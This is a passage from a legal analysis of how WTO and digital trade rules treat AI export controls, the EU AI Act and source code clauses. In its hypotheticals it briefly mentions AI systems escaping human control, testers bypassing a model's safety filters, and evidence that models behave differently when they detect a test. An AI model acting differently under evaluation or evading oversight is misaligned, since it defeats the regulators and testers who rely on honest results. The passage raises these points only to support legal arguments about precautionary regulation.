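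Taiwan has agreed to follow the US controls. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so their representative offices concluded the trade deal, AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan*. They signed it in February 2026. The United States agreed to reduce a tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*. Under Article 5.2, Taiwan must:

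- align its export controls with those of the United States, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chips
- prevent diversion of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to "covered nations", which US law defines as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran
- change its laws so that it can control unlisted goods and intangible technologies on national security grounds
- cooperate with a view to restricting dealings between its nationals and organisations on US sanctions lists and the Entity List

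*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Taiwan's economic affairs ministry was planning to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. Yee asks what "alignment" requires, since Taiwan could copy the American rules, adopt others with similar effect or update its own whenever the United States changes its rules. Taiwan has also targeted illicit exports of AI servers to China with five-year prison terms (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

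Under the agreement, if one side thinks the other has not complied, it may act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. Either side may leave on six months' notice. The United States may take Taiwan's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. If it rewarded Taiwan with easier licences, other WTO members could claim the same treatment under the MFN rule, and the United States would again need the security exception.

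Taiwan's new controls would also need the security exception. Article XXI refers to a government's protection of "its essential security interests", so Taiwan could not rely on its promise to the United States alone. In the tyres case, Brazil failed to justify an exemption when its only reason was that Mercosur law required it. Taiwan can point to the Chinese military threat to the island, which should be enough. A country facing no such threat would have more trouble justifying its controls if it accepted the same clause in return for lower tariffs.

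### An accident with an AI system

The security defence has succeeded, in whole or in part, only for governments in open conflict with another state: Russia with Ukraine, and Saudi Arabia with Qatar. But a catastrophic risk may involve no adversary. Suppose a state fears that a civilian laboratory in an allied country will lose control of an AI system, which could then damage power grids and hospitals around the world. The state stops exporting advanced chips to that country until the laboratory improves its safeguards.

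A state should be able to satisfy the opening words of paragraph (b), on essential security interests. The 2019 panel understood these interests as the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its people from external threats and keeping order at home. An AI system that spreads from abroad is an external threat even if nobody sent it. The state must also fit its ban into one of the paragraph's categories, which is much harder.

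The security exception's category for fissionable materials does not require the buyer to be hostile, so it would probably cover a state that stopped selling uranium because it distrusted the safety of a foreign reactor. Chips are plainly not fissionable materials. The exception therefore protects precautions against nuclear accidents better than precautions against accidents with technologies developed since 1947.

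The military supply category depends on the buyer rather than the type of harm. A state could refuse a foreign army chips for an autonomous weapon that might malfunction, even if it feared only an accident. Oddly, it could not use this category against a purely civilian laboratory, even if the laboratory's system were more dangerous.

The emergency category looks more flexible. In the Hong Kong case, the panel declined to say that an emergency must involve defence or military interests. If an AI system were already disabling hospitals and governments were blaming one another and cutting connections, a panel might well find an emergency in international relations. But the government must act "in time of" the emergency, and a feared accident is not yet an emergency, so the category could cover the response to a catastrophe but does not suit a restriction meant to prevent one. A feared accident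 is also very far from armed conflict, so a panel following the 2019 ruling would demand a full explanation.

The state could argue that reckless AI development had caused relations to break down. But to qualify for the security exception this way, it would first have to quarrel with its ally. This rewards governments for letting safety disputes become hostile, which makes the rule a bad one for managing shared risks.

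The security exception's UN Charter category can apply even when nobody intends harm, because the UN Security Council can treat such a situation as a threat to international peace, as it did with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. If the Council ordered governments not to supply chips to unsafe laboratories, they could obey without fear of a WTO ruling against them. A recommendation, like the UN's endorsement of the Kimberley Process for diamonds, would not be enough. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such an order.

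Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, may help justify export controls on DNA synthesisers. It obliges governments to control exports of equipment that terrorists and other non-state groups could use to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Svetlicinii and Su note that some scholars would rely on the resolution to defend Japan's controls on chip chemicals. A state could make a similar argument for putting synthesisers on its national control list to keep them from bioterrorists. The resolution would not help in the case of the AI laboratory, where nobody is trying to make a weapon.

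Without a Security Council order, the state would probably have to rely on the general exception for protecting human life. It could openly cite the risk of an accident as its reason, but it would have to prove that the ban was necessary and did not discriminate unjustifiably. Negotiators could fill the gap by adding a category for the technology to the security exception, like the one for fissionable materials in the 1947 text. They would have to define the chips or systems carefully, because the definition would almost entirely determine which restrictions the exception covered.

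### The US proposals to bar review

The United States wants WTO members to deny panels any power to review security claims. In December 2024, under President Biden, it proposed an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions. Adoption would require the votes of three-fourths of the members. In December 2025, under President Trump, it restated that each country has the sovereign right to protect its essential security interests. In March 2026 it proposed specific wording, under which a member would decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the required circumstances was present. A panel would only note in its report that the member had invoked the exception.

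Under this interpretation, a state that feared an AI accident could simply declare an emergency. The proposal would therefore protect almost any precautionary restriction on an emerging technology, including one adopted before any evidence of danger existed.

The US paper argues that litigation over security draws a trade organisation into political disputes, and that it is futile because no government would withdraw a measure it considered essential. This argument has some merit, since the United States did not accept the rulings against it in 2022. The paper also argues that many bilateral and regional agreements already leave the judgment to governments. Some do, but that can count against the proposal. The USMCA, for example, protects measures that a party considers necessary for its essential security, without listing the circumstances in which they are allowed. Article XXI does include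 such a list, which suggests that its negotiators did not want an unlimited exception.

The main textual objection to treating the exception as self-judging also rests on the list, because the categories would limit nothing if each government could decide whether there was a war, an emergency or a military buyer. *On Fissionable Cows and the Limits to the WTO Security Exceptions* reports that WTO members disagree on whether the exception is self-judging, but that several recognise limits while accepting broad discretion. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) reviews disputes back to 1949 and concludes that practice does not support a wholly self-judging exception. Ukraine raised the practical objection before the 2019 panel that the government accused of breaking the rules would decide the outcome of the case.

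The United States could lose from its own proposal. It won the rare earths dispute partly because China defended its quotas as conservation and did not invoke security, even though the metals have military uses. Under the proposed interpretation, China could restrict the same metals again and end the case by invoking Article XXI. It has already restricted other minerals in response to the US chip controls. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which it described as having potential military applications.

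Opponents can also object on procedural grounds that removing a panel's power to check the listed circumstances requires an amendment, because the circumstances are part of the treaty's text.

The 2024 proposal at least offered a remedy to countries that lose trade. They could bring a non-violation complaint, as the diamond waiver also allows affected countries to do, and seek compensation for lost benefits even if the measure was lawful. The 2026 paper does not mention this remedy in its section on security. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still considers it the right remedy and whether the guidelines proposed in 2024 are still under consideration.

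Compensation matters for restrictions meant to prevent catastrophes. If governments can restrict a technology without review but owe compensation, a government that sincerely fears a disaster can act early and pay for the trade it disrupts. One that mainly wants to protect its own industry gains less, because the payments offset some of the benefit. Without compensation, the proposal would treat both governments alike, and their trading partners could not challenge either at the WTO.

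## The EU AI Act under WTO rules

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, restricts what companies may sell and use inside the EU. It bans some uses of AI and requires testing and documentation for others, and it applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market. Because the Act mainly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the EU would have to defend it under the ordinary trade rules, whereas the United States defends its chip export controls on security grounds.

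### Goods, services or both

GATT and the TBT Agreement cover goods, while GATS covers services. A complaint against the Act would therefore begin by establishing whether an AI system is a good or a service. It can be either or both, according to *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024).

When a foreign manufacturer sells European hospitals a scanner with built-in software that marks possible tumours, GATT and the TBT Agreement apply to both the scanner and the software, because the software is imported as part of the scanner. GATS applies instead, and the TBT Agreement does not, when European customers send requests over the internet to a general-purpose AI model that an American company runs on servers in the United States, because nothing physical crosses the border.

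Many AI systems combine a good and a service. If a hospital's scanner sends its images to the manufacturer's servers for analysis, for example, the hospital is buying both. The WTO Appellate Body held in a 1997 case about magazines sold in Canada that GATT and GATS can both apply to one measure, each to its own aspect of the trade. Ko (2026), a South Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* that a government might have to notify the WTO only of its rules on the physical part, so trading partners would not see the full effect on trade.

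Downloads are the least settled case. A company can sell navigation software on a dedicated device or as a phone app, and WTO members have never agreed whether the app is a good. Sekine notes that the EU has sided with those who treat such products as services. On that view, GATS would cover a trained model that a European company downloads from abroad.

The classification matters for precaution because it can decide who bears the burden of proof. A state that challenged a safety rule for the scanner under the TBT Agreement would bear the burden, but the EU would bear it if it banned the cloud model after opening that service sector. Leading AI models reach most of their customers over the internet, so a government worried about catastrophic risk is in a weaker legal position on the systems that concern it most.

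The EU notified its proposed AI Act to the WTO as a technical regulation in November 2021. The notification was not an admission that the TBT Agreement governs the whole Act, since the TBT Committee encourages members to notify even when they are unsure of the effect on trade.

### What the Act restricts, and from when

Article 5 originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
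- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions or religious beliefs
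- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for victims

A 2026 amendment added bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

High-risk systems may enter the market if they meet the Act's requirements. These systems are either AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts, or stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible, then show that the system conforms. The scanner's provider does this within the existing approval process for medical devices. Providers of most stand-alone systems can assess their own systems, but some biometric systems need assessment by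 an independent body.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may extend these duties to models below the threshold. The systemic risks mentioned in the Act's recitals include models helping people develop chemical and biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest the Act comes to a precautionary restriction against a catastrophic risk.

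The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. It postponed the high-risk rules but kept the original bans and the duties on general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
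| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, confirms that the date for the enforcement powers did not change. The start date for the new bans comes from the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and the high-risk dates come from Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

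### Whether a ban is a technical regulation

A technical regulation is a mandatory document that sets out the characteristics of identifiable products, or the methods for producing them. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body held that a government can do this by requiring that products not contain something. A rule banning manipulative software in toys would qualify on that reasoning.

The ban on inferring emotions is harder to classify because it depends on where people use the product. An employer may not use a camera that detects its workers' moods, but a shop may use the same camera on its customers, subject to the high-risk rules. In 2014 the Appellate Body found that the EU's restrictions on seal products did not lay down product characteristics, because they depended on who had hunted the seals and why. It did not decide whether they regulated production methods. The EU could cite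 this ruling to argue that the emotion ban falls outside the TBT Agreement. The complaining state would then have to rely on GATT, and a ban that treats domestic and foreign products alike may not breach it.

The ban on police use of real-time identification is even less like a product rule, because it covers use rather than sale. The police are also government buyers, so GATT's exemption for government procurement may mean that the national treatment rule does not apply to much of the trade.

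By contrast, the high-risk requirements fit the definition of a technical regulation well. The scanner must record its own operations, reach a suitable level of accuracy and allow a doctor to oversee it, which are all features of the product. Ko likewise treats the Act's requirements as technical regulations, so the TBT Agreement's rules on testing and certification also apply to the procedures for checking compliance with them.

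### Whether the Act restricts trade more than necessary

Under TBT Article 2.2, a technical regulation may restrict trade only as far as its legitimate objective requires. Legitimate objectives include national security, preventing deceptive practices and protecting human health or safety. The list is open, so protecting fundamental rights can probably count too. The test is close to the necessity test under the general exceptions, but a panel also considers how serious the consequences would be if the objective were not met.

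Under the article, governments must assess those consequences using, among other things, "available scientific and technical information". Unlike the SPS Agreement, it does not require a formal risk assessment. That suits precautionary restrictions better, although a government would still need to produce some evidence.

For the scanner, a complaining state might propose that the EU rely on its medical device law alone. The Council of the EU (2026) gives that argument some support in an amendment text. It accepts that product-safety laws may sometimes protect the public at least as well as the Act's own requirements, and that it should then be possible to limit the overlap. The complaining state could argue that any remaining duplication is unnecessary, but it would have to show that device law covers the risk in question, such as the risk that software misses tumours more often in patients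 poorly represented in its training data.

A state could also argue, though probably not persuasively, that the postponements show the rules were never urgent. The TBT Agreement requires a reasonable interval between publishing a rule and applying it, and ministers said in 2001 that this normally means at least six months. A government should not lose its defence because it gave exporters more time.

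Article 5.1.2 sets a separate test for certification procedures. They may be no stricter than necessary to give "adequate confidence" that products conform, taking account of the risks if they do not. In a dispute over Russian certification of railway equipment, the panel accepted that greater danger can justify a stricter procedure. A defective scanner can kill people, so the EU should have considerable latitude in how strictly it certifies scanners.

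Ko notes that AI systems may keep changing after they are sold, a problem that traditional certification did not face. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned and included in the initial assessment. If the scanner learns from new images every month, the manufacturer may be unable to predict how it will change. Regulators who ignore small updates may lose confidence in the product, but requiring a full assessment for each update may breach Article 5.1.2. The Act does not clearly define which updates need a new assessment, so much depends on how regulators apply it.

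Ko also doubts whether companies can meet the data requirements, and argues that giving assessors access to a trained model may endanger trade secrets and still not explain the model's decisions. Access to source code for audits raises similar issues in digital trade agreements. But for most stand-alone systems, self-assessment already reduces the burden, and a complaining state would struggle to find a much less restrictive alternative that still involved checking the systems.

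### Whether the bans breach the EU's services commitments

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that the Act's bans on certain AI practices could conflict with both agreements. The bans on social scoring and on systems that manipulate vulnerable groups may restrict access to the EU market and may discriminate between like AI-powered goods or services. Soprana identifies likeness as particularly difficult to assess because the technology changes so quickly.

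The market-access claim depends first on the EU's schedule of commitments, which in 1994 opened computer services, including data processing, almost without limits. An AI model offered through the cloud probably falls under that heading. The EU could reply that the classification depends on what customers buy. A system that ranks job applicants might count as a recruitment service, a sector in which the EU's commitments are much more limited.

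If the commitment applies, a panel has to decide what service the EU has banned. Under the gambling ruling, a ban on a committed service counts as a quota of zero. A company that sells only analysis of employees' emotions can argue that the EU has banned its entire service. The EU can answer that the service is data processing, which remains open, and that it has only regulated how suppliers provide it. The company can reasonably reply that the gambling ruling also found a breach where a government blocked just one means of delivering a service.

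Discrimination would be harder to prove. The complaining state could argue that a banned social score and a lawful credit score are "like" services, since both use personal data to rate people. But it would also have to show that the difference in treatment harms foreign suppliers as a group compared with European ones. Sekine assumes there is no discrimination because the Act does not distinguish by origin, but accepts that a neutral rule can discriminate in practice.

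The compute threshold is more exposed to that argument than the bans are. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations is expensive, and most of the companies that do it are American or Chinese. A complaining state could say that the EU set the threshold where it would mainly affect foreign companies. Under the TBT Agreement, the EU could defend such an effect by showing that it stems entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The Appellate Body ruled in 2016, in a case about Argentina's financial rules, that the non-discrimination provisions of GATS do not allow this defence, so under GATS the EU would have to plead an exception. The EU's case would be stronger because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models, which both show that the EU is concerned with risk rather than size or nationality.

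Duties that fall short of a ban may come under GATS Article VI, on domestic regulation. Sekine considers that requirements such as human oversight could be "technical standards" under this article. In a sector it has opened, a government may not apply such standards if they undermine its commitments by being more burdensome than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service" and nobody could reasonably have expected them when it made those commitments. The last condition is relevant to tests for systemic risk, which nobody expected in 1994.

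The reference to quality fits catastrophic risks poorly. A model that explains how to make a pathogen may be very useful to the customer, while the people protected by testing for that ability are mostly third parties. If a panel read "quality" as quality for the customer, it might find the testing unnecessary, and the EU would then need to rely on the exception for protecting human life.

### Public morals and public order

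The EU could also invoke the public morals and public order exception that the United States used in the gambling case. A footnote allows the public order defence only where there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Sekine thinks the Act's aims can fit the listed exceptions, with fundamental rights counting as part of public morals, but sees the necessity requirement as the main obstacle. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, also expect disputes over trade restrictions on AI to depend on whether an exception is available.

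The public morals exception suits some of the bans better than the rest of the Act. The ban on child sexual abuse material is easy to defend, because nearly every society condemns such material and no milder rule would achieve the same aim. The duty to keep technical documentation has little to do with standards of right and wrong, so the EU would do better to defend it as a way to protect safety or prevent deception.

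The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools is in between. The complaining state could propose requiring workers' consent instead, and ask why reading emotions is wrong in an office but acceptable in a shop. The EU could answer both points by saying that workers and pupils cannot easily refuse, whereas a customer can leave. This is a good answer if the EU can support it with evidence. The medical and safety exception should not harm the defence, as long as foreign suppliers can use it on the same terms as domestic ones.

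Defending the Act with a broad appeal to democracy or social order would be riskier. According to *Collective AI risks fall outside EU regulation* (2026), an analysis by the Swedish government's National Board of Trade, the EU rules mainly address technical risks and harm to individuals, and do not cover the gradual effects of lawful AI on society. A complaining state could use this finding to argue that the Act contributes little to such a broad aim.

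Suppose the Commission ordered the American company to withdraw its cloud model because tests showed that the model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The EU could rely on the exception for protecting life, and it would have evidence about the specific model, which is more than governments imposing precautionary restrictions usually have. If testers had repeatedly bypassed the model's filters, the EU could use those results to reject filters as an alternative to withdrawal. It would also have to order the withdrawal of any European model with the same results.

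The services agreement's security exception offers little help in defending the Act. Sekine concludes that the exception's emergency category does not cover the Act in peacetime, but leaves open whether the categories for military supply and UN Charter duties do. Those also look unpromising, because the Act expressly excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes.

Sekine concludes that a panel could find the Act consistent with WTO rules, but this conclusion depends on the exceptions. Soprana asks whether the bans may conflict with the obligations, so the two disagree less than they seem to. In *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules*, Fang considers both the obligations and the exceptions for the banned practices, and finds that the bans may breach GATS but that the EU could escape liability in specific circumstances. That seems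 right for most of the bans. The EU could have avoided the uncertainty by excluding the banned practices from its services commitments, but it made those commitments three decades before it wrote the Act.

### China's complaint in the TBT Committee

WTO members can question one another's rules without starting a dispute by raising a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee. They often do so before the rule is final. According to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025), China raised eight points about the proposed AI Act, including that its definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. China later stopped asking for a change, and the definition in the final Act remained broad.

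In 2022 China also objected to a requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", arguing that this was unrealistic for machine learning and asking the EU to delete or clarify the phrase. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". The new wording is closer to what China wanted, but critics had also said the original burdened developers too much, so the change does not show that the committee influenced the EU. In Lachmann's view, the EU explained its law to others but made little use of their input.

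The EU did not argue that AI was outside the committee's remit. Governments had made that argument before; South Korea, for example, said a standard for wireless internet platforms belonged under GATS. Lachmann finds that such objections have become rare, which suggests that members now accept discussion of software in a committee on goods. That acceptance does not bind a panel, which would still have to apply the TBT Agreement's text.

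Azevedo (2025) examines how the committee's notification and discussion procedures could reduce the differences between countries' AI rules. Lachmann's evidence gives limited grounds for optimism. Of 47 concerns about digital products up to summer 2025, the EU had to answer 16, and China raised 14 of those. Several exchanges, especially those about China's cybersecurity laws, consisted largely of repeated statements. All 11 disputes that led to findings under the TBT Agreement had also been raised as concerns in the committee, but the great majority of concerns never become disputes.

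If China did bring a case, it could end in a binding ruling, because China and the EU both belong to the substitute appeal arrangement.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States has relied more on threats than on WTO law. President Trump warned of retribution if the EU imposed the AI Act, according to GRIP's *EU sticks to AI Act provisions banning ‘unacceptable risk’ from technology*. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That month the EU and the United States agreed in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not settle which barriers those were. In December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not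 change its approach.

Some American critics do argue from WTO law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, told the US Trade Representative that a draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme would effectively set zero quotas for foreign suppliers, contrary to GATS. The scheme is separate from the AI Act, but a cloud provider could make a similar argument against the Act's bans.

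The effect of the pressure on the Act is hard to measure. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, as American companies had wanted, but European companies had asked for the same delay, and the Commission said the technical standards were not ready. The EU also added bans and kept to its timetable for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, most of which come from American companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for those models. The pressure may have helped delay parts of the Act, but it did not remove the parts that most directly concern dangerous AI.

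### International standards as a safe harbour

Under TBT Article 2.4, a government must use relevant international standards as a basis for its technical regulations, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation meets the stricter test of being "in accordance with" such a standard and serves one of the objectives named in Article 2.2, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining state can rebut this presumption.

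Article 2.2 names human safety and national security but not fundamental rights. A rule to stop AI from helping to make weapons could therefore qualify for the presumption, but a rule against biased hiring software may not, even if it followed an international standard exactly.

The AI Act contains a different presumption, under which a company's high-risk system counts as meeting the Act's requirements if it follows the EU harmonised standards that cover them. European standards bodies write these standards, which the Act requires to reflect EU values and fundamental rights. If the EU finds the available standards inadequate, it can adopt its own specifications. Ko warns that adopting them in place of international standards could breach Article 5.4, which requires certification procedures to follow international guidance where it is suitable. The EU would have to explain why that guidance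 was inappropriate for its purposes, and different views about privacy or bias might be a sufficient reason.

Many AI standards already exist. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 31 published by the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and 36 more in development. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had published over 100. The best-known ISO and IEC standards describe how an organisation should manage AI and its risks. None appears to set tests or limits for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps make a biological weapon or escapes human control. An EU code of practice for general-purpose models does address these risks, but it is voluntary guidance under EU law, not an international standard.

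Without a relevant standard, Article 2.4 does not constrain a government that regulates catastrophic AI risk, but the government gets no presumption in its favour either. A weak standard could leave cautious governments worse off. Suppose ISO recommended a short questionnaire for developers of dangerous models, and a state required months of laboratory testing. A trading partner could argue that the state should have based its rule on the questionnaire. Under a 2002 ruling on the labelling of sardines, the partner would have to prove that the questionnaire was effective and appropriate for the state's objective, which would be difficult if the state aimed to eliminate the risk.

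Governments that want the safe harbour should therefore take part in drafting and ask for a standard that lists the dangerous capabilities, sets a minimum level of testing and allows a state to prohibit a system that fails. The standard would protect a rule on a robot or scanner with a model built in, but not directly a rule on the same model in the cloud, because GATS has no equivalent presumption. Article VI requires panels only to take account of international standards when they judge domestic regulation. A services agreement could close this gap with a clause under which a restriction on an AI system is presumed necessary if the restriction follows the agreed standard, however the system reaches its users.

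## Source code clauses in digital trade agreements

Regulators who test an AI system before its release may want to examine how it works as well as what it does. Some trade agreements restrict this with a source code clause, which forbids a government from making a foreign company disclose its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) as a condition of selling software in the country. A government can breach the clause even if it demands the same disclosure from its own companies.

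### Why software companies wanted the clause

Companies usually sell software in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read, and they keep the source code secret. They feared that foreign governments, especially China's, would demand the code and pass it to local competitors. In 2014 China told companies selling computer equipment to its banks to hand over source code, but suspended the rules the next year. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose text appeared in 2015, included a source code clause, although China was not part of the deal. According to National Law Review's *TPP's Electronic Commerce Chapter*, no earlier US free trade agreement had contained such a commitment.

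Rangel and Wallach (2024), in *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code & Algorithms*, found that source code clauses are still uncommon, appearing in only 12 of 181 agreements with digital trade terms. They consider the clause unnecessary because the WTO's intellectual property agreement already obliges every member to protect confidential business information, including source code. They add that a government that ignores the existing rule will ignore a new one, so the clause mainly restrains governments that follow the law.

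This argument is only partly convincing. The WTO rule protects a secret from misuse but does not generally stop a regulator from demanding it. A company that distrusts a government's promises therefore gains some protection from a ban on such demands, but the ban also keeps out honest inspectors.

### The Trans-Pacific and North American wording

Article 14.17 of the TPP, reproduced by Intellectual Property Watch (2015), forbids a party to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. The eleven countries that stayed with the TPP after the United States withdrew kept this clause. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, opens with almost the same wording but extends the ban to algorithms.

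| Feature | TPP Article 14.17 | USMCA Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | All software |
| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Covered if "expressed in that source code" |
| What governments may still require | Changes to the code so that the software complies with the law; disclosure connected with patents | Code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |

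The TPP does not define "mass-market" or "critical infrastructure". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cybersecurity and the TPP*, a blog post from the time, predicted endless disputes because nearly all mass-market software is also used on computers that run critical infrastructure. AI models raise the same problem. If a power company uses the same model as millions of households, a government could argue that the whole model falls outside the clause, and the developer that only the power company's copy does. The USMCA avoids this dispute by dropping both limits. Rangel and Wallach find it odd that US negotiators gave up the exclusion for critical infrastructure, since regulators have an obvious reason to inspect software there.

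The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". According to Rangel and Wallach, the wording the United States proposed at the WTO in 2019 was broad enough to cover descriptions of algorithms. It could therefore have blocked rules that require developers to document how their systems make decisions. The USMCA's text is less clear on this. A regulator that asks for a general summary of a model's safeguards is probably not asking for an algorithm, but one that asks for every step of a filter might be.

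Both clauses protect only software owned by a person of another party. The United States can therefore demand source code from American AI developers, but Canada and Mexico cannot. All three can demand it from Chinese developers, though demanding it only from them would risk breaching the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule.

### Three demands on an AI developer

A large AI model contains relatively little source code, which sets out the model's structure and how to train it. Training produces the weights, billions of numbers that largely determine what the model does. Inspectors who want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will learn more by testing its responses than by reading its code. Neither clause stops a government from requiring such tests. But inspectors may need the code to check that the safety filters work as the company says, or that the company trained the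 model as it reported.

| Demand | TPP | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Source code for a routine audit before release | Probably forbidden for a mass-market model | Probably forbidden for all models alike; arguable for one named model |
| Model weights | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, though a developer could call them part of an algorithm |
| Source code after an incident | Probably allowed, unless it becomes a condition of further sales | Expressly allowed |

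Under the TPP, a government may order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but it may not require access to the code as a condition of sale to check whether a change is needed. The USMCA gives regulators more room because its exception covers a "specific" inspection or examination. Public Citizen (2025) argues that the exception allows action only after documented harm, and that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. However, the text does not mention harm or suspicion, and many inspections are routine. A regulator could argue that examining one named model before release is "specific" enough. Examining every model this way would cancel the rule, and a panel would probably resist that reading.

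A safer law would begin with documents and tests, and let the regulator demand a particular developer's code only if questions remained. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach to high-risk systems. The USMCA exception also poses a difficulty for governments that rely on outside experts, because it provides for disclosure to "the regulatory body". Public Citizen warns that this limits independent audits.

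A government might also require access to code as a condition of a licence to train a model, instead of as a condition of selling it. Neither clause mentions training, so this requirement might fall outside both, though the developer could argue that training a model involves using software. This matters for catastrophic risks because a model could escape its developer's control before anyone sells it.

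Neither agreement mentions model weights. Programmers do not write them, so the ordinary meaning of "source code" probably excludes them. The USMCA also protects algorithms, and a developer could argue that the weights and the code together make up the steps by which the model produces an answer. But the USMCA protects only an algorithm expressed in the source code, and the weights are normally in a separate file. If weights are excluded, the clause protects the less valuable part of the product. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so a leak from a regulator's office could cause the harm the regulator fears. Whatever the trade rules allow, a government would be wise to inspect weights on the developer's computers.

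After an incident, the USMCA lets a regulator require a company to preserve its source code and make it available, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The TPP has no such provision, but an order to produce evidence may not breach its source code clause, because such an order is not obviously a condition of sale. The order would look more like a condition of sale if the regulator suspended the model until the company complied.

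A government that breached either clause could still invoke an exception. World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016) shows that, for electronic commerce, the TPP incorporates the GATS exceptions for public morals, for life and health, and for compliance with other laws. To pass the necessity test, a government that demanded source code to protect life would have to explain why querying the model was not enough. It could do so with evidence that models behave differently when they detect a test.

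The TPP's security exception is easier to use than the WTO's. Like the USMCA's, it allows any measure that a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, without the WTO's list of categories. A government could therefore invoke it because it fears an accident with a civilian AI system.

### The American reversal of October 2023

In 2019 the United States proposed its USMCA language in the WTO talks on electronic commerce, known as the Joint Statement Initiative. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine also covered source code in their proposals, according to CUTS Geneva (2023). About 90 members eventually joined the talks.

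On 25 October 2023, the United States told the other participants that it no longer supported its proposals on source code, the free flow of data across borders, and rules that make companies store data locally. In a statement quoted by National Chengchi University (2023), it said many countries were reconsidering these subjects and it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for the debate. Kanth reported that China asked for an explanation at the meeting and apparently got no answer.

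Business groups objected to the reversal. Murphy (2023), of the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the effect on American companies and workers would be "swift and painful". The technology industry association CCIA (2023) described the abandoned proposals as core trade rules. The reversal was less complete than it looked, since on 29 October the United States joined the other G7 countries in a statement opposing "digital protectionism", according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

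Rangel and Wallach supported the withdrawal because Congress was considering many bills to regulate AI. They compare a ban on access to code with a treaty that barred health agencies from asking for a new medicine's formula and test data before approving its sale. The comparison goes too far, since an AI regulator can run the model and demand the results of safety tests. It still has some force, because a medicines regulator that could only observe a drug's effects on volunteers would be poorly placed to judge it.

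Their better argument is that the clauses became outdated quickly. The TPP's members signed it in February 2016. By 2019 one of them, Japan, had an agreement with the EU whose source code clause added exceptions for competition remedies, intellectual property enforcement and government procurement. If negotiators discovered that many new needs in three years, they are unlikely to foresee what AI inspectors will require in ten. Defenders could answer that the Japanese agreement shows governments can improve the clause, but they did so in a new treaty, and amending an old one normally requires every party's consent.

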